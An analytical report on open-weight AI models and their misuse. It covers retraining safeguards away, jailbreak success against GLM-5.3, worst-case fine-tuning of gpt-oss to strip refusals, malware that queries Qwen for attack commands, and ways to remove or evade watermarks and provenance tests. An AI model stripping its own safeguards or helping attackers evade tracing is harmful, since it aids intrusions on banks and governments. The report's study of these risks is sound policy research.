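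Anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. The House committee estimates that this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. Only one person has to pay for it, because everyone else can download the modified model.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. In the summer of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison, though GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that refusals hardly interfered with its own tests of GLM-5.2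 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones is the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it on a set of tests. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 on that index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, scored about 159. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, by then nine months old, scored about 141.

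The American government's estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. It later judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

One reason for the difference may be the choice of tests. Developers can train for a public benchmark, even unintentionally, more easily than for a private one. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. According to the post, its data are imperfect and some hosts may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

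Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability are closer together. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025. The institute warned that open models might not match the big jump made in April by two closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Two months later, according to the House committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gave that range for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's model at the time. The UK AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the longer figure in October does not prove that the gap had widened.

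A single launch can make the gap between open and closed models look much smaller. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's latest model had scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 4 November. When UK AISI and CAISI tested its previous model, Kimi K3, in July, it performed well below the newest closed models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), so a good general score may not carry over to hacking.

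Together, these estimates suggest that a bank or government has roughly four to eight months between seeing an ability in a closed model and facing it in an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. By comparison, American officials took at least five months to sanction one buyer of Houthi drone parts after Yemeni officials had opened his container.

### What a downloader still needs

The largest open models are far too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1,500 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. A user would have to rent servers or pay a host. But the hardware needed for a given level of capability shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for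 consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less.

Running a model on someone else's hardware can be very cheap. The UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack on a corporate network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model was much less successful than the other two.

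Skill is harder to assess. The institute's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On a network with no defenders, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled. Someone relying on GLM-5.2 alone would have needed to know what to do next. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed a narrower task, turning published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each before users had received the fixes.

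A user who wants to adapt a model also needs data. For a customer-service assistant, that might mean a few thousand past conversations, which a company already has. An armed group that wanted a model to plan drone routes would need records of flights and air defences, which it could get from few sources other than its own fighting or a patron.

Iran supplied most of these things only to the groups it chose, and gave the Houthis far more than the Fatemiyoun Division. Alibaba does not choose who downloads Qwen, and downloaders do not have to prove their loyalty or wait for an instructor. The Fatemiyoun could have downloaded any open-weight model that Hezbollah could, but they would still have lacked the money, engineers and safe place to work that a patron provides.

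The House committee sees China's policy as closer to patronage. Its report describes open release as a deliberate strategy, backed by state investment and subsidised computing, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Users who lost access to new versions would fall behind but could keep running the versions they already had.

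A capable model can also do some of the instructor's work by explaining a task at the user's level and correcting mistakes. Tests like the UK AISI's measure what a model can do on its own, not how much it helps a beginner. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same task to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare their results. The gain probably depends on the task. When the work happens entirely on a computer, an *agent* (a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself) may do it without teaching the user anything. Building a long-range drone also takes materials, tools and practice, which a model can't supply by answering questions.

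After hackers broke into several banks in the autumn of 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people without specialised skills could now hack easily with AI (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The case does not settle whether he is right, because nobody had established who the attacker was.

### Documented misuse

The Korean attacks, which came to light on 30 September, are the best-documented case of harm. Two weeks later, the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected.

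CrowdStrike, an American security company, linked the attacker to open models in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), its report on the attacker's computers. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that automates security testing, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Separate sessions used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

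The evidence that the breaches happened is strong, because the banks and the regulator confirmed them. The evidence about which models the attacker used is fairly good but comes from one company. The evidence that open weights were decisive is weak, because the attacker also had a closed model and may have paid for DeepSeek's model as an online service. The banks had problems of their own. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October.

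The president's remark about unskilled hackers is also doubtful in this case. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a résumé for a security researcher, giving an age of 26 and a university in southern China. If those details were real, the attacker was not a beginner. But they may well be false, because the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19.

In *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), CrowdStrike also described a spying campaign by Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. The group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), it targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work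 from a server that the attackers had left exposed at times, which is good evidence about the tools. However, no government or victim had publicly confirmed the intrusions when Bot Mutiny published its summary in early November, and the group did not necessarily get into most of the organisations it targeted. A state-backed group could probably have found another model, so the marginal risk from DeepSeek's release may have been small in this case.

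There is less evidence from armed conflict. The main example is the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, and China could train models of its own. Neither of CrowdStrike's cases involves an armed group like those Iran supports. Fraud and sexual abuse imagery are harder to trace to a particular model, because a fake message or picture often carries no reliable sign of the program that produced it.

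Defenders use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. The Korean figures support Papadatos on this point, since nearly a quarter of the firms that regulators reviewed had unfixed deficiencies.

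### Distillation

Capability can also spread when nobody copies any weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers until it gives similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

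The House committee, citing federal investigations, says that major Chinese developers collected answers from leading American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from. It also claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

The first claim is more credible than the second. An American developer keeps records of its accounts, so it is well placed to notice when thousands of them are used to ask questions in a suspicious pattern. Those records don't show how much a Chinese model improved after training on the answers. Chinese companies also do a lot of their own research, and Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that copying accounts for less of Chinese industry's progress each year. The committee chairs want Congress to penalize this kind of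 copying, which gives them a reason to state the accusation strongly. Their own report says that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some of the transfer may be ordinary business.

A crackdown on distillation could help to test the second claim. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models might come to trail by up to nine months. If the gap grew after American companies closed the accounts, that would be some evidence that the copying had mattered. But Ahmed also blames export controls and problems with Chinese chips, and their effects would be hard to separate from the crackdown's.

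Distillation resembles the way American engineers modelled a cheap attack drone on captured Iranian ones. The engineers could learn what they needed from a few wrecks, but a developer that distils a model needs a great many answers from a service that someone else runs. The service's owner therefore has repeated chances to notice and close the accounts, although the people behind them can open new ones, much as a sanctioned buyer of drone parts can register another company. Closing accounts no longer helps once the developer has trained its own model and published the weights. Some abilities of a model whose weights an American company never released may then end up in a file on Hugging Face, and in any derivatives that users make from it.

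## Tracing a model, its descendants and its output

An investigator looking into the suspected misuse of an open-weight model may want to know which model it was, which earlier model it descends from, or which model produced a particular text, program or attack. Researchers can establish descent fairly well if they can query the suspect model or, better, examine its weights. They are much worse at identifying the model that wrote a given text, and no test on a model can identify the person who was using it.

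### Naming a model

Outsiders who use a model through a company's service can't see its weights, so they have to recognise it by its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) recorded which first *tokens* (words or pieces of words) each model tended to give, then assigned each model to the family of its closest match. This was correct for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% for chance. That accuracy is enough to suggest where to look next, but far too low to support an accusation.

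*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a shortcut, comparing token counts, with worse results. Many services report how many tokens a prompt contains, and models that split text in the same way report the same counts. The shortcut worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it, but on pairs set aside for a final check, it recognised only half of the related pairs it could measure. Matching counts are good evidence that two services split and package text in the same way, but not that one model descends from the other.

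### What uploaders declare

The easiest evidence of descent to get is the uploader's statement. People who publish a derivative model on Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and the site uses these statements to link parents and children. Researchers rely on them too. For *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected popular models from the site, dropped those that had no stated parent or had more than 3 billion parameters, and kept 455.

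An uploader can omit the parent model or name the wrong one, much as the shipping papers in Aden described drone parts as industrial equipment. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes the commercial motive. A start-up can fine-tune another company's model and claim to have trained its own from scratch to avoid the licence terms.

Documentation can also be wrong without any apparent motive. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested a model that researchers often use to study training. They found that its developers had almost certainly trained it on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states. The p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no connection, was about 10⁻⁶⁰.

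### Testing descent by asking questions

Nikolić and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative should keep giving many of its parent's answers. Their provenance test needs no access to the weights:

1. Send N random prompts to the suspect and to the candidate parent, and work out their agreement μ, the share of prompts on which both give the same next token. The prompts have no obvious continuation, because nearly any model would finish "To be or not to" with "be".
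2. Do the same with *control models*, which are certainly not ancestors of the suspect, to learn how often unrelated models agree with it by coincidence.
3. Conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if it agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

To decide what counts as significant, they use a z-test, which compares a difference with the random variation normal for a sample of that size. In its usual form,

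z = (μ − μ_c) / √(2p(1 − p) / N),

where μ_c is the agreement with the control and p is the average of the two rates. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. With 300 prompts, z is about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. With 3,000 prompts, z is about 3.9, and chance would produce it about one time in 20,000.

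Each extra control also adds another chance of a fluke, so the researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the strongest comparison must have a p-value below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the weakest.

They tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the descents they reported were real, and they detected 80–90% of the real ones. With more prompts, the test found more real descents but also picked up slight similarities between unrelated models, so more of the descents it reported were false.

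The result also depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, 55% of the descents the test reported were real on a benchmark of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% on a more varied one. If the controls were general chatbots, a medical model would resemble another medical model far more than it resembled the controls, but this would show only that the two models share a subject, not that one descends from the other.

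Heavy fine-tuning can cause the opposite error by making a derivative stop behaving like its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that the next-token predictions of CodeLlama, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, differ more from Llama 2's than do the predictions of two models unrelated to Llama 2. This is a problem for any test based on general resemblance, though good controls reduce it.

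In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test whether one model descends from another by looking for shared mistakes. They ask the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep 40 that it consistently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. They then ask the suspected descendant these questions and count how often it picks the same wrong options. Right answers would be poor evidence because many models give them. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions picked the same wrong option as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, also from Alibaba but not a descendant, matched on 10, which is what random guessing among four options would give.

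On 770 pairs of models, their method detected 87.8% of the real relationships while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated pairs. At the same error rate, the test from Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19.4%, largely because many of the suspect models received prompts in a chat format while the originals received plain text. When every model received plain text, the best of the older tests detected 81.6%.

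A false-positive rate of 1% can still produce many false accusations. If a regulator screened 10,000 models, of which 100 descended from a dangerous one, it would find about 88 of the descendants and wrongly flag 99 other models. Zhang and colleagues rightly warn against using the scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. The method is better suited to drawing up a shortlist that people then check by other means.

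Qiu and colleagues designed their method to produce such a shortlist. It compares the suspect model with every candidate, moves the closest one to the list if it stands out from the rest, and repeats this until none does. In an experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. The method's statistical guarantee limits the chance of leaving out a real ancestor but not the chance of including other models, though few were included in this experiment.

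Closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidate parents for five models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's and Meta's models on answers from its own model. The true parent came first for one of the five and second for the other four, usually behind a sibling from the same developer. An investigator who only needs to identify the developer could accept that mistake, but a court deciding which licence applied might not.

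Most of this work used small models. The largest in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 14 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many. There is no obvious reason why the tests should fail on bigger models, but companies that deploy bigger models may fine-tune them for longer. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the tests. Someone who knew which question set Zhang and colleagues drew on could train a model to answer those questions differently.

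### Testing descent from the weights

An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can do much better. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order has no effect on the model's answers. Random numbers at the start of training determine which unit ends up in which position, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them. If two models have similar units in the same positions in every layer, they almost certainly share an origin.

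Zhu and colleagues turned this into a test. For each unit in one model, they find the most similar unit in the other, and they use a rank correlation to measure how well the positions of the matched units agree. The correlation is 1 if every unit matches the one in the same position and close to 0 if the positions are unrelated. Because the order of units in an independent model is random, they can calculate an exact p-value without control models.

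Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, including CodeLlama and Llama 2, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 originally. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

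Someone could defeat this version by shuffling the model's units, which would not change its answers. Zhu and colleagues built another version around two sets of weights that would have to be shuffled in the same way to keep those answers unchanged. This version no longer gives exact p-values, but its values were almost zero for every related pair, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had used as the starting point for a smaller one.

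Kuditipudi and colleagues trace a model's descendants using the order of its training data, a record that normally only the developer has. Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than early ones. If a suspect model shows the same pattern on the developer's randomly ordered examples, it very probably descends from the developer's model. They got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The three that came closest to escaping detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The developer has to keep the record, though, and outsiders can check the result only if the developer publishes at least part of it.

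A derivative model therefore meets the first of the four conditions, that people can recognise a thing after someone has altered it, about as well as a drone does, and perhaps better. These tests can show that two models share an origin but not which came from the other, so two children of the same parent look much like a parent and child. They also miss distillation, because the copier trains a separate model with its own starting weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, as does *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares weights in a different way.

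### Marks in text

Investigators often have only a model's output to examine. A company that runs a model itself can prepare for this by adding a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice, to the text.

A model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary before each choice. The method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the preceding tokens to seed a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a new "green list" at each step. The company's software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model then chooses as usual, so the finished text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

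Anyone who knows the rule can check a text without having the model. The checker works out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens, and calculates the score given in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023):

z = (s − γT) / √(γT(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens in the text, γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance, and s is the number found. The top line is the excess over chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation.

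If the checker finds 80 green tokens in a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, that is 30 more than the 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(50 × 0.75), or about 6.1, so z = 30 / 6.1 ≈ 4.9. Many researchers use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should reach about three times in 100,000, according to *REMARK-LLM* (2023). Unmarked text should reach 4.9 about once in two million texts.

A short text with the same share of green tokens gives a much weaker result. If 16 out of 40 tokens are green, z is only about 2.2. A company can compensate by raising the green scores more, but the writing may suffer. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that this kind of score can produce more false alarms than the formula predicts.

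A company that runs a service could give each customer a different green-list rule. The mark would then identify the model and also the account that used it, which is usually what people most want to know. This works only while the company controls the software that chooses the tokens.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that someone who has downloaded a model's weights controls the software that runs it and can leave out the watermarking step. They therefore studied watermarks that developers build into the weights, so that the model produces watermarked text even with ordinary software. One way is to train the model on watermarked text until it learns to produce the watermark itself. Another is to add small random changes to some of the weights and later test whether a text fits those changes.

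The marks held up well under compression but not under fine-tuning. With the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts, Gloaguen and colleagues detected 99% of the texts from a model trained on watermarked text. The detection rate fell to 35% after 500 steps of further training on general web text and to 22% after 2,500 steps. After 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics, it was 55%. One of the other marks sat in an extra part that most models don't have, so anyone could delete it.

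Later designs have done somewhat better. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the mark and its detector together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model has learned. It detected 92% of marked texts with 1% false alarms. With 5% false alarms, it detected 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier methods. *MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenStamp* (2026) also report marks that last longer or do less harm to the writing, though the detector in *OpenStamp* does not yet have a statistical guarantee.

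Even these figures are too weak for screening, because a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million unmarked posts. Fine-tuning for 1,500 steps is also not much work for someone who wants to remove the mark, and as with safeguards, only one person has to do it.

A developer can also test whether its model wrote a text that carries no mark. Kuditipudi and colleagues retrained copies of a model on the last part of its training data in a different order, then checked whether a text was more probable under the original than under the copies. A few hundred tokens were sometimes enough. But the method stopped working once a user had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% as much data as it was originally trained on. A version without retraining needed several hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a few novels. This version might help a developer estimate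 how much of a social network's text its model had written, but not whether the model wrote a particular message.

### LAMEHUG

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, published a report on malware it called LAMEHUG. According to The Hacker News (2025), government offices had received emails with the malware in an attachment, sent from hijacked accounts by people posing as ministry officials. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking tools, says the malware used Hugging Face's online service to send requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which replied with one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents. The malware ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers' servers.

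Investigators needed no statistical test to identify the model LAMEHUG used, because a program that calls a hosting service has to specify which model to use. A watermark would have helped little. With γ = 0.25, 17 tokens in a 30-token command would have to be green to reach the usual detection threshold, and the model has little choice of words because Windows accepts only certain commands.

The hosting service did offer a better lead than a drone wreck usually does. Requests to such a service normally carry an account's key, and the host can see when they arrive and from which addresses. Police could ask for those records, much as German investigators could demand documents from the companies that sold to Hezbollah's buyer. But the account may have belonged to someone else. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the attackers had already taken over an email account and ran their operation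 from other people's hacked servers.

CERT-UA linked the attack, with a "moderate level of confidence", to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), noted that CERT-UA had given no reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CERT-UA used account records. The choice of model can't have been strong evidence, because anyone could have used Qwen.

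If the attackers had run Qwen on their own computer, Hugging Face would have had no account to look up. They could also have had Qwen generate the commands in advance and written them into the malware, which would then have looked like any other malicious program. Investigators might never have suspected that a model was involved. Known cases therefore probably overstate how often attackers rely on hosting services.

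### A model compared with a drone part

An investigation of a model could follow the same steps as Conflict Armament Research's work on drone parts but would usually end much sooner.

A drone carries its parts to the target, so even a failed attack leaves investigators something to examine. A model stays on the user's or host's computer, and the victim receives only its output. Investigators therefore cannot run the stronger tests unless the attacker makes a mistake, as the group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda did when it left a server exposed.

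If investigators do get hold of the model, comparing it with others is easier than comparing drones, which outsiders can examine only if whoever captured them agrees. Anyone, including the accused company, can download the main open-weight models, run the test and check somebody else's result.

A serial number belongs to one object, so it can lead to one shipment. All copies of a released model are identical, so even a perfect match points equally to everyone who has a copy. The release date shows the earliest that anyone outside the company could normally have used the model, but it does not narrow the list of users as a shipment record does.

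There is also no sale to trace. Hugging Face may have a record of which network addresses downloaded a file, but that record would not cover copies passed on afterwards. A developer could try to give each downloader a slightly different version, but everyone would have to identify themselves, and a copy would still show only who first downloaded the file.

A rare part can help identify a drone's source even without a maker's name, as the gyroscopes in the Abqaiq drones did. But so many people use Qwen that finding it in an attack rules out almost no one. Tracing can show which developer's model someone used but seldom who supplied it, and often no one did, because the user downloaded it.

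By contrast, if a group fine-tunes its own private version of a model and investigators find that version on two captured computers, the match links the two cases, as the distinctive mark on Islamic State weapons did in Syria. Like the mark, the version would be rare because one group had made it.

Provenance tests may be most useful on ordinary companies, because an auditor can question their products and they usually have little reason to disguise a model. To test whether an American product ran on a particular Chinese model, an auditor could put the 40 general-knowledge questions from Zhang and colleagues to its chatbot in under a minute, although a customer-service bot may refuse to answer them.

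## Where a released model can still be stopped

A provenance test can identify a model only after someone has it. Preventing someone from getting a model is much harder than keeping a drone engine from an armed group.

### Copies and cargo

If a navy seized 90% of the engines bound for an armed group, a far higher share than anyone has managed off Yemen, the group could build at most a tenth of the drones it planned.

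Now suppose a government wants to keep the same group from getting a published AI model. The group could get the file in 20 ways, such as the developer's page, a mirror site, a file-sharing network or an acquaintance with a hard drive. The government blocks each route with a probability of 90%. Its chance of blocking all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one stays open is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

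An armed group needs only one open route to get a complete copy of the model. With about 20 independent routes, the government would have to block each one with a probability of about 99.5% to cut the group's chance of getting a copy to 10%. With 100 routes, blocking each with a probability of 99% would still leave the group a 63% chance.

The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, so that blocking one doesn't change the odds of blocking the others. If a single filter covered all 20 routes and either worked or failed everywhere, the group's chance would be 10% instead of 88%. If the routes formed three independent clusters, each blocked or left open as a whole, it would be 27%. Dependence can also raise the group's chance. When users open a new site each time one is blocked, some route is nearly always open, and the chance approaches 100%.

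Before a model is published, the developer can control access because every copy has to come from its own servers. It loses that advantage within hours of publication. Someone whose download fails can also try again after losing only a few minutes, whereas a dhow crew that runs into a patrol may lose its boat and go to prison.

A government or company that wants to limit misuse can act before the first copy gets out, or it can control something else that the user needs and cannot copy, such as computing time, an account with a hosting company or a physical material.

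### The decision to release

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss is the best-documented attempt to find out before release how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the researchers took the part of the attacker. They assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

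First they trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and training material that experts had helped collect. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models.

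In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and lost on the other three. On outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It never beat o3 at hacking, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already rated o3 below the level it calls High, which covers models that could, for example, give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

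The researchers retrained only their own model, so they underestimated what the Chinese models could do with the same retraining and overestimated the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Other flaws make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. The training sets were small, the tools around the model were simple, and the team did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Restoring them might have made little difference, because OpenAI's o4-mini, trained without the same reduction in biology data, did no better on biology tests. But this also suggests that the filter provided very little protection.

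The harder problem is that the result shows only what a good team could do with the methods of August 2025. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can apply the methods of 2026 to it, and OpenAI can't undo the release. OpenAI also released the model after the tests, so they don't show whether a company under commercial pressure would act on a bad result.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected defenders under Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities.

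A five-month head start is useful if defenders use it. The 10,000 figure counts vulnerabilities found, but hospitals and banks are protected only when fixes are installed. Five months is also close to the most that one developer could expect to gain by holding back a model, since UK AISI estimated that the best open model was four to seven months behind the closed ones on hacking.

In August, Zhipu also delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 so that selected security partners could test it for about two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject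 malicious tasks.

The only safeguards released with a model's weights are those trained into the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in that comparison, but others broadly agree about GLM-5.3's capability. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

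Two weeks is also short for outside testing. CAISI finished its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Zhipu published it. If Zhipu had given CAISI that model at the start of a two-week delay, a 22-day test would have ended eight days after the public release.

Restricting a model to approved users works badly if they receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. If each of 1,000 approved users had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A developer can avoid this by keeping the weights and letting approved users run the model through accounts, but then the model is no longer open-weight.

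The last weakness is the number of developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese companies that publish strong open-weight systems. If each had a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would publish would be 52%. Their decisions probably aren't independent, because a company may publish after a rival does, which makes restraint by all seven less likely. But an order from Beijing could stop all of them at once. The government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access. Its motives would be commercial or strategic, but the restrictions could do more to limit misuse abroad than any one company's safety policy.

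Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model in stages as they show that its risks are manageable. Their proposal depends on shared thresholds, because at present one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### Hosting platforms

After release, a platform such as Hugging Face can delete a model or *gate* it, which means asking users to identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading it. But people who saved a model before it was deleted can upload it again elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned those made to imitate real people, after pressure from its card payment processors. Much of the material was sexual. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face.

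The payment companies were a choke point for Civitai, which needed them every day, but not for the model files. Even a willing developer has trouble withdrawing a model. Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, and other users put up a mirror on the same platform.

Deletion can still reduce harm when the harm depends on how many people use a model. Many people who make fake sexual images of a classmate would give up if their first search for a model found nothing. If 10,000 people want such a model and 90% stop looking, 1,000 remain, a reduction similar to that from seizing cargo. For a determined group that needs only one copy, the 88% figure is more relevant. Platform removal is therefore more promising against harassment and petty fraud than against an armed group or a state's hackers.

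A platform also holds the weights, which investigators usually lack, so it could run the stronger tests of descent on every upload and find a banned model that somebody had renamed. The uploader could move to another site, but would lose some casual users with each move.

### Hosts and cloud companies

People who can't run a large model on their own computers rent them from a cloud company or use a company that hosts the model, and either company can ask who its customers are.

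OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their closed models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration has limits, since Chinese developers allegedly used fraudulent accounts for distillation.

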